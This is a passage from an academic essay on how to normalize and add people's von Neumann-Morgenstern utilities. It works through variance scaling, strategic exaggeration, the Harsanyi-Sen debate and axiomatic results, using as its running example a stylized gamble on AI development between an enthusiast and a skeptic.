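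Other proposals restrict the set in other ways. In *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), the scale covers only the Pareto frontier, the outcomes that we cannot improve for one person without making another worse off. The post *Best utility normalisation method to date?* sets the unit by comparing each person's favourite option with letting a randomly chosen person decide, so a person's unit depends on what other people want. If 60 people favour the gamble and 40 oppose it, a random choice disappoints a supporter 40% of the time and an opponent 60% of the time. Dividing 1 by these rates gives each supporter a weight of 2.5 and each opponent 1.67, so the gamble wins by 150 to 67. The majority benefits from both its numbers and its larger weights, a difficulty that the post acknowledges.

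### Equal variance and equal say

The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord favour the variance scale. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, they look for a scale that gives everyone an "equal say". They mostly discuss how a person who is unsure which moral theory is right should combine the theories' verdicts, but they regard combining people's utilities as formally the same problem.

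They object that the 0 to 1 scale ignores everything between the two ends. They imagine Sophie, who gives 99% credence to a form of utilitarianism on which value can't rise above that of ten billion happy lives or fall below that of ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family with a lie. On the 0 to 1 scale, the lie is as bad according to the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are according to utilitarianism. Sophie would have to tell the truth, even if she gave the second theory a credence of only 0.000001%. That theory has this influence because it puts almost every action at one end of the scale or the other, so most decisions involve its full range but only a tiny part of utilitarianism's.

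The same effect applies to the skeptic, but very mildly. The skeptic's utilities are 0, 0.9 and 1, so two outcomes are near the top and one is at the bottom, while the enthusiast has one outcome in the middle. This makes the skeptic's utilities more spread out, so equalizing the variance reduces the skeptic's weight and raises the threshold from 30% to 31%.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also give a geometric argument, which treats a person's three utilities as the coordinates of a point in space. Someone who is indifferent between all the outcomes has three equal utilities and no influence on the decision. The further a person's point is from the line of such points, the more say the person has. The ordinary distance from that line is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's utilities, so people have an equal say when their variances are equal. For the 0 to 1 utilities,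 the distances are 0.71 for the enthusiast and 0.78 for the skeptic, and rescaling the utilities to make the distances equal gives the 31% threshold.

The scale depends on how we measure distance. If we use the largest difference in any single coordinate, we get the equal-range scale. If we add up the differences in all the coordinates, we get a scale based on the average distance from the median utility. With only three outcomes, counted equally, the second scale is the same as the first, so the threshold would be 30%.

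The three philosophers also give an argument based on voting power. They ask how much a person would gain, on average over all the ways the others might vote, from a small increase in their own share of the vote. If we measure this gain on the same scale we use to make the decision, only the variance scale makes it equal for everyone. This is a good reason to use variance if we want equal influence. But influence differs from welfare, and the three disagree with one another about whether equal influence is any evidence of how the values of different theories really compare.

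Unlike the 0 to 1 scale, the variance scale also requires a probability or some other weight for each outcome, so the choice of scale becomes a choice of weights. We counted the three outcomes equally. If we instead give the catastrophe a weight of 1% and divide the rest evenly between the status quo and the good future, the skeptic weighs 2.4 times as much as the enthusiast and the threshold is 22%. If we ignore the catastrophe, only the difference between the status quo and the good future is left, which gives the equal-gain scale and a threshold of 16.7%. Similarly, ignoring the good future gives the equal-loss scale, and ignoring the status quo gives the equal-range scale.

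Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggest using the decision-maker's prior probabilities, the ones held before learning anything about the world. With several people, we would need a single set of probabilities for all of them. The three also prefer to equalize the variance over all the decisions a person might face, rather than within each one. If we scale within each decision, no decision can matter more to one person than to another. This can also lead to cycles, in which society chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. As we saw, scaling over two options turns the sum into a majority vote, and majority votes are known to produce such cycles.

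Looking beyond the decision at hand brings back the problem that outcomes not on offer affect the threshold. If we add the future with a welfare of +150 and count all four outcomes equally, the variance threshold falls from 31% to about 25%.

### Exaggeration

Once people know that a scale gives them weight, they may have a reason to misreport their preferences. The 0 to 1 scale works much like range voting, in which voters score each candidate between 0 and 1. A voter who wants as much effect as possible gives 1 to the acceptable candidates and 0 to the rest.

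Suppose everyone agrees that the good future is the best outcome and the catastrophe the worst, so that people can misreport only how good the status quo is. If the skeptic claims that the status quo is just as good as the good future, the skeptic's reported threshold is 0% and the pair's threshold falls from 30% to 25%. This lie would stop a gamble with a 27% chance of catastrophe. The enthusiast can respond by claiming that the status quo is as bad as the catastrophe, which makes the enthusiast's reported threshold 100%. If both exaggerate, the pair's threshold is 50%, which is the enthusiast's true threshold.

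In a larger group, exaggeration can let a minority override a large majority. A group of 25 enthusiasts and 75 skeptics would have a threshold of 20% if everyone answered honestly, so it should refuse the gamble at a 22% chance of catastrophe. But if everyone exaggerates, the enthusiasts report 100% and the skeptics report 0%. The average is 25%, so the group accepts a gamble that three quarters of its members oppose. When everyone exaggerates like this, the group accepts the gamble whenever the share of people in favour is larger than the chance of catastrophe.

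The incentive is stronger on the equal-gain scale, where a lower threshold also brings a higher weight. If one person in a hundred reports a threshold of 0.01% and the other 99 are enthusiasts, that person has a weight of 10,000 and each enthusiast has a weight of 2. The group's threshold is then just under 1%, compared with 49.5% on the 0 to 1 scale. The equal-loss scale gives the same kind of power to people who claim to accept almost any risk.

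Equalizing the variance weakens the incentive to lie, because extreme answers are more spread out and so get a smaller unit. The skeptic still gains by claiming that the status quo is as good as the good future, which lowers the pair's threshold from 31.0% to 26.8%, slightly less than the five-point drop from the same lie on the 0 to 1 scale. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about earlier joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, no normalization is immune to lying if it respects unanimous preferences and does not let one person decide.

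## Is a sum of these utilities a sum of welfare?

Normalizing vNM utilities puts them on a common scale but doesn't justify adding them. The economist John Harsanyi offered a justification in 1955 by proving that a society that satisfies a few modest-looking conditions must rank gambles by a weighted sum of its members' vNM utilities. He saw this as a new foundation for utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another when it contains more total welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected that a sum of vNM utilities need not be a sum of welfare.

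### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi imagined an observer who ranks lotteries on behalf of society as a whole. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem with these conditions:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms.
- Society's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- Society respects the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If at least one person prefers lottery A to lottery B and nobody prefers B, society prefers A.

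Take any vNM utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ for the n people, and any vNM utility function V for society. If the conditions hold, there are positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ and a number b such that, for every lottery L,

V(L) = a₁U₁(L) + … + aₙUₙ(L) + b

where each function gives the expected utility of L.

To see where the sum comes from, suppose that the good future could reach one person without reaching the other. We toss a coin. Under one plan, heads brings the good future to both the enthusiast and the skeptic, and tails leaves both with the status quo. Under another plan, heads brings it to the enthusiast alone and tails to the skeptic alone. Each person has an even chance of the good future under either plan, so both people are indifferent, and society must be indifferent too. Since society also goes by expected utility, this means that

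V(both) + V(neither) = V(enthusiast alone) + V(skeptic alone)

and therefore that

V(both) − V(skeptic alone) = V(enthusiast alone) − V(neither)

Giving the enthusiast the good future adds the same amount to society's utility whether or not the skeptic has it. Society's utility is the sum of each person's separate contribution.

Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, proves the general result with linear algebra. Shifting probability from some outcomes to others changes each person's expected utility in proportion to the size of the shift, and the effects of two shifts add up. The same is true of society's expected utility. If a shift leaves every person's expected utility unchanged, the Pareto principle requires that society's also be unchanged. So the change for society depends only on the changes for individuals, and it must be a weighted sum of them.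 If a shift benefits one person and leaves the others indifferent, society must prefer it, so that person's weight is positive.

Someone who cares about equality may already object, because under the first plan neither person can end up worse off than the other. Hilary Greaves (2017) notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. Sen's objection does not depend on this, so we can grant Harsanyi's conditions for now.

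### The missing weights

In the AI gamble, the theorem implies that society's threshold lies between a 10% and a 50% chance of catastrophe. At 10% the skeptic is indifferent and the enthusiast prefers the gamble, so society must prefer it. At 50% the enthusiast is indifferent and the skeptic prefers the status quo, so society must refuse the gamble. If the catastrophe, the status quo and the good future are the only outcomes, the theorem doesn't narrow the range further, because every threshold within it corresponds to some pair of positive weights.

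The weights also depend on the utility functions we start with. If we halve all the skeptic's utilities, we have to double the skeptic's weight to keep society's ranking the same. *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark 2008) lists this as a separate objection of Sen's. Even a utilitarian who counts some people more than others needs weights that do not change with our choice of utility functions.

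In some groups the weights are not unique even after we fix everyone's scale. Two enthusiasts with identical preferences could have weights of 1 and 3 or of 2 and 2, and society would rank every lottery the same way. To determine each person's weight, we need a pair of lotteries where only that person prefers one to the other. The enthusiast and the skeptic each have such a pair. The enthusiast's is the status quo and the gamble with a 10% chance of catastrophe, because the skeptic is indifferent between them.

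According to Mongin and Pivato, Harsanyi saw in 1955 that different observers would arrive at different weights. He later proposed choosing everyone's utility function so that the weights come out equal. We can always do this, but the theorem's conditions don't establish that the resulting units are the right ones. Fixing the weights requires further axioms or another kind of evidence.

### Adding or multiplying

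Sen accepted that if society had settled on its weights, its vNM utility would be a weighted sum of individuals' vNM utilities. But he saw no obligation to use vNM utilities when we talk about welfare. They help to predict choices under uncertainty, while utilitarians want to know how well off people are.

Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, developed Sen's objection more formally. A person's preferences put lotteries in order, and many sets of numbers fit the same order. Expected utilities are one such set. If we write U(L) for the expected utility of lottery L, then e^U(L) is another, because it rises whenever U(L) does. And since

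e^(U₁(L) + U₂(L)) = e^U₁(L) × e^U₂(L)

a society that multiplies these exponentials ranks all lotteries exactly as a society that adds expected utilities. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, the enthusiast's and the skeptic's utilities on the 0 to 1 scales add up to 1.6 for the gamble and 1.4 for the status quo. The products of the exponentials are 4.95 and 4.06. Both methods favour the gamble, and they would agree about any other pair of lotteries.

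But adding welfare and multiplying it are very different moral views. Someone who multiplies would rather have two people at welfare levels of 4 and 4 than at 1 and 8, although the total is lower. Harsanyi's society adds welfare if vNM utility measures welfare, but multiplies it if the exponential of vNM utility measures welfare instead. The theorem's conditions are compatible with both, so they don't by themselves favour adding.

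In a chapter of the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, John Roemer gives an example where the difference between vNM utility and welfare matters. Alicia and Bogdan each get a welfare of √x from x dollars. When they face a lottery, their welfare is the square root of its average payout, so they always prefer the lottery that pays more on average. Their vNM utility for x dollars is therefore x. If society has $100 to divide between them and adds their vNM utilities with equal weights, the total is 100 however it divides the money. A utilitarian would choose an equal split, because it gives a total welfare of about 14.1, compared with 10 if one person gets everything. Unequal weights are worse, because society then gives all the money to the person with the larger weight. Roemer used the example against Harsanyi's other result, the impartial observer theorem, but it also applies here.

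Roemer explains Alicia's preferences by supposing that she is usually miserable and perks up when she faces a lottery. This explanation is weak because, if the excitement makes her better off, winning $100 in a lottery is a different outcome for her from simply receiving it, and we should have listed the two separately. But the objection doesn't depend on the excitement. Our skeptic who is averse to risk in welfare W has a vNM utility of (1 − e^(−rW))/r, and adding this to the enthusiast's utility does not give the pair's total welfare either.

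Mongin and Pivato point out that the objection is logical. It shows only that vNM utility might not measure welfare, but some critics have wrongly concluded that it does not. Harsanyi's defenders can still look for a reason to think it does.

### Harsanyi's reply and Broome's

Harsanyi himself did not offer much of an argument. In 1977 he replied that Sen wanted society to choose exactly as utilitarians would while avoiding the name, which he called a "camouflage operation". Greaves, who sides with Harsanyi, thinks he missed the point. If we accept the theorem's conditions, society's choices are the same whatever we call the numbers. But someone who already believes that total welfare matters will want to know whether the theorem supports or conflicts with that belief, which depends on what the numbers measure.

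John Broome's reply in effect defends Bernoulli's hypothesis. In a passage that Greaves quotes, Broome doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another, as opposed to which is better. We have to give such comparisons a meaning, and one way is to weigh possible gains against possible losses. Suppose it is better for a person to have an even chance of $1,000 or nothing than to have $500 for certain. The gain from $500 to $1,000 is as likely as the loss from $500 to nothing, so the gain must count for more. On Broome's approach, saying that the gain is the larger difference in welfare means that it counts for more in this way.

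Mongin and Pivato use the same gamble to argue the other way. If a person prefers the gamble, their vNM utility satisfies

U($1,000) − U($500) > U($500) − U($0)

This inequality only restates the preference for the gamble, although it looks like a comparison between two improvements. It may no longer hold if we describe the same preferences with a different function, such as the cube of expected utility. Reading it as a statement about welfare assumes that vNM utility is the right function to use.

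In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected-utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. But he denied that it gives a compelling moral reason to measure welfare by vNM utility. He also argued that another of Broome's proposals relies on comparisons of strength of preference in addition to the vNM axioms. If so, the proposal does not provide a measure of welfare from gambles alone.

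Broome's approach also has the drawback that nobody can be averse to risk in welfare, because it treats the size of a loss as nothing more than its importance in gambles. Whenever a person refuses an even chance of a gain or a loss, we must conclude that the loss was bigger. Bell and Raiffa's decision maker was nervous about uncertainty and also valued the second $2,500 less than the first, but on Broome's approach only the difference in value could be a reason to turn down the gamble.

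### How much better is "twice as good"?

Greaves thinks this drawback is less serious than it looks, because Sen's question to Harsanyi may have no answer. Sen assumed that there are definite amounts of welfare, which vNM utility may or may not match. Greaves doubts that words like "well-being" and "happiness" were ever precise enough to pick out such amounts, at least before decision theory.

She compares the situation to a team moving cube-shaped packages of different sizes. Somebody asks whether a package that is twice as big needs a doorway that is twice as wide. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. The answer is yes if it refers to the length of a side and no otherwise, and studying cubes further would not reveal which meaning was correct. Similarly, we might agree about which lives are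 better without there being any fact about how much better they are.

When a word is indeterminate in this way, we can reasonably give it a more exact meaning, as long as we respect what people already use it to say. Physicists did this with "mass" after the theory of relativity, because Newton's term could have meant either of two quantities. In Greaves's view, Harsanyi did the same for welfare. He should have made clear he was proposing a definition, but he did not overlook some other quantity that utilitarians were already talking about.

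Greaves considers a few other ways to define differences in welfare. We could count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or measure whatever in the brain produces happiness, such as the concentration of a hormone. We could also look for aspects of life, such as health and housing, that contribute separately to how good a life is, and build a scale from the trade-offs between them. The first two proposals assume that welfare is just happiness, and neither guarantees that equal steps matter equally. The third requires aspects that contribute separately, and these are hard to find. Choosing between gambles at least involves comparing the importance of one change with that of another. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" either always agreed with vNM utility or was indeterminate between that and something else.

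The argument is persuasive against anyone who treats the exact size of a welfare difference as obvious. But Greaves begins with a ranking of lotteries by how good they are for a person, not by how much the person likes them. The two rankings are the same if whatever people prefer is better for them. If the skeptic's caution is bad for the skeptic, however, the skeptic's choices do not reveal the ranking that Greaves needs.

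The other limit is how we already talk about welfare. Greaves calls it a platitude that $100 does more for someone when they are on the breadline than when they are comfortably off. But Alicia's vNM utility is linear in money, so if it measures her welfare, $100 does the same for her however rich she is. For people like Alicia, Harsanyi's definition would contradict ordinary usage rather than make it more precise. The AI gamble may suit Greaves's argument better, since few people have a firm view of how much a very good future would add to their welfare compared with how much a catastrophe would take away.

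### Starting from sure outcomes

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi by adding the independent idea of welfare that Sen had complained was missing from the theorem. They imagine a traditional utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total welfare and has not thought about gambles. Their main assumption is that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Together with some technical assumptions, this implies that each person's welfare is a vNM utility function for that person. It follows that any society that meets Harsanyi's conditions ranks sure outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

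We can see why by trying to extend the ranking when the skeptic is averse to risk in welfare. The old-school utilitarian is indifferent between these three sure outcomes, because each has a total welfare of 50:

- The enthusiast has 50 and the skeptic has 0.
- Each has 25.
- The enthusiast has 0 and the skeptic has 50.

By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must add the enthusiast's vNM utility to k times the skeptic's, for some number k. The skeptic's utility is 0 at a welfare of 0, about 15.2 at 25 and about 20.2 at 50, so the total is 50 if the enthusiast gets everything, 25 + 15.2k if the two split equally, and 20.2k if the skeptic gets everything. The second total equals the first only if k is about 1.65, and the third equals the first only if k is about 2.47. No single k makes all three equal, so the extension is impossible unless the skeptic's utility rises in a straight line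 with welfare, which would mean that the skeptic is neutral to risk in welfare after all.

This improves on Harsanyi's reply because Fleurbaey and Mongin do not assume from the start that equal differences in vNM utility are equal differences in welfare. Greaves objects that they are wrong to treat welfare as a determinate quantity separate from vNM utility. But Sen also treated it that way, so they can fairly do the same when arguing against him.

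But we can also run the argument backwards. If we are convinced that the skeptic is averse to risk in welfare, we should conclude that an old-school utilitarian cannot accept all of Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose a gamble affects only the skeptic, with a 20% chance of a welfare of −50 and an 80% chance of +50. It would raise the skeptic's expected welfare by 30, yet the skeptic would refuse it. The Pareto principle then requires society to refuse it too, whereas a utilitarian who maximizes expected total welfare would accept it. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that rejecting the Pareto principle for lotteries or the vNM axioms for society would avoid their conclusion, and that people have criticized both on other grounds.

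### A theorem without lotteries

Another way to support adding utilities is to define them without gambles. In 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt gave axioms for comparing improvements, such as whether going from y to x is a greater improvement for a person than going from w to z. If the comparisons satisfy the axioms, we can represent them with a utility function whose differences are larger for greater improvements. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as with vNM utility.

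C. M. Harvey proved a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for these functions in 1999, and Hosoya gives a version of it. The theorem assumes that society, like each person, compares the sizes of improvements. It also assumes that society respects the Pareto principle for sure outcomes, and that if two changes are equally large improvements for every person, they are equally large for society. Society's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, which here measure strength of preference. The theorem again leaves the weights open.

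One theorem supports adding vNM utilities, and another supports adding strengths of preference. Hosoya proves that if both theorems apply to the same society, and at least two people each prefer some outcome to another, then each person's vNM utility function must match the one that measures their strength of preference, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

A simplified version of Hosoya's example shows how a sum of vNM utilities could conflict with strength of preference. Ann's vNM utility for x thousand dollars is √x, but in strength of preference every dollar matters equally to her. Ben could receive a benefit that adds 1 to his vNM utility. Society adds their vNM utilities with equal weights. Going from $0 to $1,000, from $1,000 to $4,000 or from $4,000 to $9,000 adds 1 to Ann's vNM utility each time, so society must count each gain as equal to Ben's benefit. But in strength of preference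 these gains are worth 1, 3 and 5 to Ann, so Ben's benefit can't be equal to all three.

Hosoya finds the agreement between the two functions suspicious, since one is about risk and the other is not. He suggests that one of Harsanyi's assumptions is stronger than it seems: the requirement that society be indifferent whenever everyone is. If a lottery affects only one person's money, society must then evaluate it exactly as that person does, and so adopt that person's attitude to risk. Hosoya thinks that people should be more careful when they act for others than in their own affairs. One could answer that when only one person stands to gain or lose, that person's attitude should count, but this is an argument for respecting people's choices, and it would apply even if the choices did not maximize their expected welfare.

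Both Hosoya's result and Fleurbaey and Mongin's depend on comparing outcomes in which people fare differently. Hosoya requires that we can combine any level of well-being for one person with any level for another, at least in imagination. He gives an example where we can't, so Harvey's theorem does not apply. In that example the two kinds of utility differ, but society can add up either kind and rank the sure outcomes the same way. Our case is similar if we consider only a catastrophe, a status quo and a good future that everyone shares. The conflict appears when we ask whether it is better to give the good future to the enthusiast or to the skeptic.

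### What this means for the skeptic

Suppose first that differences in welfare are meaningful in themselves, and that the enthusiast and the skeptic would each gain 50 from the good future and lose 50 in a catastrophe. Adding their vNM utilities distorts the comparison between the two people, as we saw with the different scales. Even if an extra unit of welfare counts equally for both at the status quo, it counts nine times as much for the skeptic as for the enthusiast at the catastrophe, and a ninth as much in the good future.

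To avoid the distortion, society could add up expected welfare instead. It would then accept the AI gamble up to a 50% chance of catastrophe, which is higher than any positive weights on vNM utilities allow. But it would also override the skeptic's preferences about gambles that affect nobody else. To prevent this, it could ask what sure level of welfare each person finds exactly as good as the gamble, and add those levels. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, the level is 30 for the enthusiast and about −14.5 for the skeptic, so society accepts the gamble. Under this rule, society accepts up to about a 28% chance of catastrophe. The rule satisfies the Pareto principle and agrees with the utilitarian about sure outcomes, so by Fleurbaey and Mongin's argument it must violate a vNM axiom, in this case independence.

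The table compares the three rules. It also includes the skeptic who is neutral to risk in welfare and expects to gain only 5.6 from the good future.

| What society adds | Threshold if the skeptic is averse to risk in welfare | Threshold if the skeptic is neutral to risk in welfare | Conflict with Harsanyi's conditions if the skeptic is averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| vNM utilities, with any positive weights | Between 10% and 50% | Between 10% and 50% | None |
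| Expected welfare | 50% | 35.7% | Pareto principle |
| Sure welfare as good as the gamble | 28% | 35.7% | Independence for society |

For the risk-neutral skeptic, adding vNM utilities gives the same 35.7% as adding welfare, provided we choose units so that one unit of utility is one unit of welfare for both people.

Suppose instead that differences in welfare have no meaning apart from gambles. Then the two skeptics in the table are the same person under two descriptions. We can't say that this person would gain as much from the good future as they would lose in a catastrophe, because the only available measure makes the loss nine times the gain. So the sum can't be giving the skeptic too much weight for losses and too little for gains, and society can't override the skeptic on the ground that the gamble would raise their expected welfare.

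The skeptic's choices among gambles still don't determine the skeptic's unit. The pair's threshold is 16.7% if we choose that unit to match the two people's gains and 35.7% if we choose it to match their losses. Greaves accepts this point against Harsanyi, and her argument concerns only how one person's gains compare with the same person's losses. She allows that comparisons between people may have a meaning of their own. If they do, one of these units could be wrong, but we would need something other than the two people's gambles to find out.

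## Can axioms single out one scale?

Harsanyi's theorem allows society to give people any positive weights. Several economists have since added axioms that fix the weights. Most of them arrive at relative utilitarianism, under which the joint threshold of the enthusiast and the skeptic is a 30% chance of catastrophe. Others derive different scales from axioms that sound just as reasonable. In each case, one axiom is mainly responsible for the choice of scale, and so determines how much weight a cautious person gets.

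### Relaxing Arrow's condition

Many of these proposals start from a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow looked for a rule that turns individual rankings of outcomes into a ranking for society. He required the rule to always give a complete and transitive ranking, follow unanimous preferences and not let one person dictate the result. He also required independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that society's choice between two outcomes depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions, and Sen later showed that the result still holds when people have vNM preferences over lotteries.

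The vNM preferences don't help because Arrow's condition keeps society from using most of the information in them. If we may look only at the status quo and the catastrophe, we can tell that both people prefer the status quo, but not that its utility is 0.5 for one and 0.9 for the other, because those numbers also depend on the good future.

Dhillon and Mertens therefore weakened the condition. Their version requires society to ignore people's preferences about an outcome only if the outcome is redundant, meaning that some lottery over the other outcomes is exactly as good for everyone. Börgers and Choo use similar axioms and give a simpler proof that makes each axiom's effect on the weights easier to see.

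Their separability axiom requires the relative weight of two people to depend only on those two people's preferences. A planner who satisfies it can't give someone extra weight for having unusual preferences, for instance to protect a minority. But the planner could still give more weight to more cautious people.

The invariance axiom rules this out. Suppose that a catastrophe, the status quo or a good future would affect only one person, and that everyone else is indifferent among the three. The person starts out like the enthusiast, with a utility of 0.5 for the status quo, and then becomes as cautious as the skeptic, with a utility of 0.9. The status quo is redundant both before and after the change, because everyone would accept some lottery over the other two outcomes in its place. The axiom therefore requires the person's weight on the 0 to 1 scale to stay the same. The equal-gain scale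 would raise that weight from 2 to 10, the equal-loss scale would lower it from 2 to 1.11, and the variance scale would also change it, so all three violate the axiom.

We can turn any set of preferences into any other by changing the utility of one outcome at a time in this way, so each person's weight must be a constant. An anonymity axiom then makes the constants equal. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many outcomes as people.

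Dhillon and Mertens defended their version of invariance by pointing out that the change leaves the set of achievable utilities the same. The person's best and worst outcomes still have utilities of 1 and 0, and lotteries can still give any utility in between. But this is true only because we described the change on the 0 to 1 scale. If we instead hold the status quo at 0 and the good future at 1, the catastrophe falls from −1 to −9, and the set of achievable utilities becomes much larger. The defence works only for someone who already thinks that the utilities of a person's best and worst outcomes should stay fixed when their caution changes. Börgers and Choo don't rely on this defence. They present their axioms as a description of how a planner might choose, and say that whether the axioms are morally plausible is irrelevant to their purpose.

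In 1998 Amrita Dhillon published a derivation of relative utilitarianism from an axiom that aggregating preferences within subgroups and then combining the results should give the same ranking as aggregating everyone's preferences at once. In 2017 Börgers and Choo published a counterexample to one of the results that Dhillon used. They report that the errors affect both the statement and the proof of her main theorem, and that they don't know whether either can be repaired. In 2024 it was still an open question whether her axioms characterize relative utilitarianism. The theorem that Dhillon and Mertens published in 1999 relies on a weak monotonicity condition and a continuity condition instead of the subgroup axiom. Without continuity, their axioms would let a person's weight depend on how many others share that person's preferences.

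### Equal claims

Another way to fix the weights is to say when two people have equally strong claims. The economist Uzi Segal called a paper published in 2000 *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad*. It concerns how to divide a bundle of resources, and the principle in its title is enough to equalize ranges. Suppose society is indifferent about which person gets the whole bundle while the others get nothing. If we replace dictator i by dictator k, person i drops from best to worst and person k rises from worst to best. Nobody else is affected, so indifference requires

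aᵢ[uᵢ(everything) − uᵢ(nothing)] = aₖ[uₖ(everything) − uₖ(nothing)]

where aᵢ and aₖ are the weights from Harsanyi's theorem. The weighted ranges are equal, as they are in relative utilitarianism.

Fleurbaey and Zuber explain that defenders of the 0 to 1 scale, including Segal, treat everyone's best outcomes as equivalent because they think this is fair, not because they assume everyone enjoys them equally. Luce and Raiffa objected that if a rich person and a poor person face only small gambles over a single dollar, the scale counts the dollar equally for both.

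Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, apply the idea of equal claims to any two lotteries. If exactly two people disagree about which lottery is better, everyone else is indifferent, and the two preferences are equally strong, society should be indifferent. They measure the strength of a preference by the difference in utility on the 0 to 1 scale. Their proof then takes only a few lines. Suppose that moving from one lottery to the other raises person j's utility by d and lowers person k's by d. Society is indifferent, so

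aⱼd − aₖd = 0

and the two weights are equal.

The enthusiast gains 0.5 from getting the good future instead of the status quo. The skeptic loses the same amount, 5/9 × 0.9, from facing a 5/9 chance of catastrophe instead of a certain status quo. The axiom therefore treats the enthusiast's claim to the gain and the skeptic's claim to avoid the loss as equal. But if both people have a welfare of −50 in the catastrophe, 0 in the status quo and +50 in the good future, the enthusiast gains 50 and the skeptic's expected loss is about 28. Compared with using expected welfare, the axiom strengthens the skeptic's claim to avoid a loss and weakens the skeptic's claim to the good future, which is worth 0.1.

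The proof would also work with another unit. If we assumed instead that everyone prefers the good future to the status quo with the same strength, it would give the equal-gain scale and a threshold of 16.7%. So the impartiality axiom turns a measure of preference strength into weights but does not determine which measure to use.

Karni and Weymark call their measure a normative judgment, which treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being even if they do not. They also argue that differences in probability are a natural measure, that vNM utilities are easy to compute with, and that two claims of equal strength remain equal if we reduce both by the same proportion. These arguments support using vNM utilities rather than, say, their square roots, but they apply to any choice of unit. Only the assumption of equal capacity supports the 0 to 1 scale in particular. Karni and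 Weymark describe the arguments as contentious, and they don't claim that their theorem is a compelling case for relative utilitarianism.

### Which outcomes set the scale?

The 0 to 1 scale needs a set of outcomes from which to take the best and the worst. Peitler and Schlag trace the dispute over this set to two restrictions in Arrow's work. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, as they define it, people's preferences about outcomes that are not on offer don't matter. Under menu independence, which Arrow assumed without stating, removing some options does not change how society ranks the rest. Peitler and Schlag keep one restriction in full and relax the other as little as they can.

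To do this, they call an outcome comparable to a set of others if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over that set, possibly a different lottery for each person. In the AI gamble, the status quo is comparable to the catastrophe and the good future, because the enthusiast finds it exactly as good as a lottery between them with a 50% chance of the good future, and the skeptic finds it exactly as good as one with a 90% chance. The status quo is not redundant in Dhillon and Mertens's sense, because no single lottery over those two outcomes is exactly as good as the status quo for both people.

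Society must scale utilities over the options on offer if it may take the menu into account but must ignore the removal of comparable options. It must scale them over all possible outcomes if it may instead consider outcomes that are not on offer but must ignore preferences about comparable ones. Both theorems also assume that society satisfies the vNM axioms, respects unanimous preferences and treats people alike. For n people, they require at least 2n + 4 outcomes.

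The proofs derive equal weights from a construction similar to Segal's dictators. Peitler and Schlag imagine, for each person, an outcome that is best for that person and worst for everyone else. They show that society must be indifferent among these outcomes, which is possible only if everyone's range has the same weight.

The two rules respond differently when people think of new AI futures. If society scales over all possible outcomes, adding an even better future lowers the threshold and adding an even worse one raises it, as we saw in the example. A future that everyone places between the existing extremes has no effect. If society scales over the menu, imagining a new future doesn't change the scale, but adding a new project to the menu can.

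Suppose the options are the status quo and a gamble with a 20% chance of catastrophe. The enthusiast prefers the gamble and the skeptic prefers the status quo, so when we stretch each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, each option totals 1 and they tie. Now someone proposes a reckless project with a 90% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of the good future. On the original scale, the enthusiast's utilities for the status quo, the gamble and the reckless project are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, and the skeptic's are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. When we stretch each set to run from 0 to 1, the status quo gets 0.57 from the enthusiast and 1 from the skeptic, while the gamble gets 1 and 0.88. The gamble now wins by 1.88 to 1.57, only because we added an option that both people consider much worse than the other two.

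A better project can have the opposite effect. Suppose an ambitious project also carries a 20% chance of catastrophe but otherwise gives both people a welfare of +150. The enthusiast likes it so much more than the ordinary gamble that their score for the ordinary gamble falls from 1 to 0.27. The skeptic still prefers the status quo and now ranks the ordinary gamble last. The status quo therefore beats the ordinary gamble by 1 to 0.27.

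The economists Yannai Gonczarowski and Ella Segev avoid the first of these effects in *Quantifying Inefficiency*. Their scale covers only the Pareto frontier and follows from six axioms. The axiom that fixes the range is another version of independence. It requires that removing some outcomes not change the differences in society's evaluation of the remaining ones, as long as each person's best and worst outcomes on the frontier are still as good as before. The other axioms require society to respect unanimous preferences, treat people alike, evaluate lotteries by their expected value, give the same result for several identical copies of a society as for one, and assign zero inefficiency to at least one option.

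Both people prefer the status quo to the reckless project, so the reckless project is not on the frontier and the tie remains. This answers one of Arrow's objections to the 0 to 1 scale, which he called "extremely unsatisfactory" because such outcomes could affect the result. But the ambitious project affects the frontier scale, because both people prefer it to the ordinary gamble.

| Options on the table | Menu scale: status quo | Menu scale: ordinary gamble | Frontier scale: status quo | Frontier scale: ordinary gamble |
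|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo and ordinary gamble | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus the reckless project | 1.57 | 1.88 | 1 | 1 |
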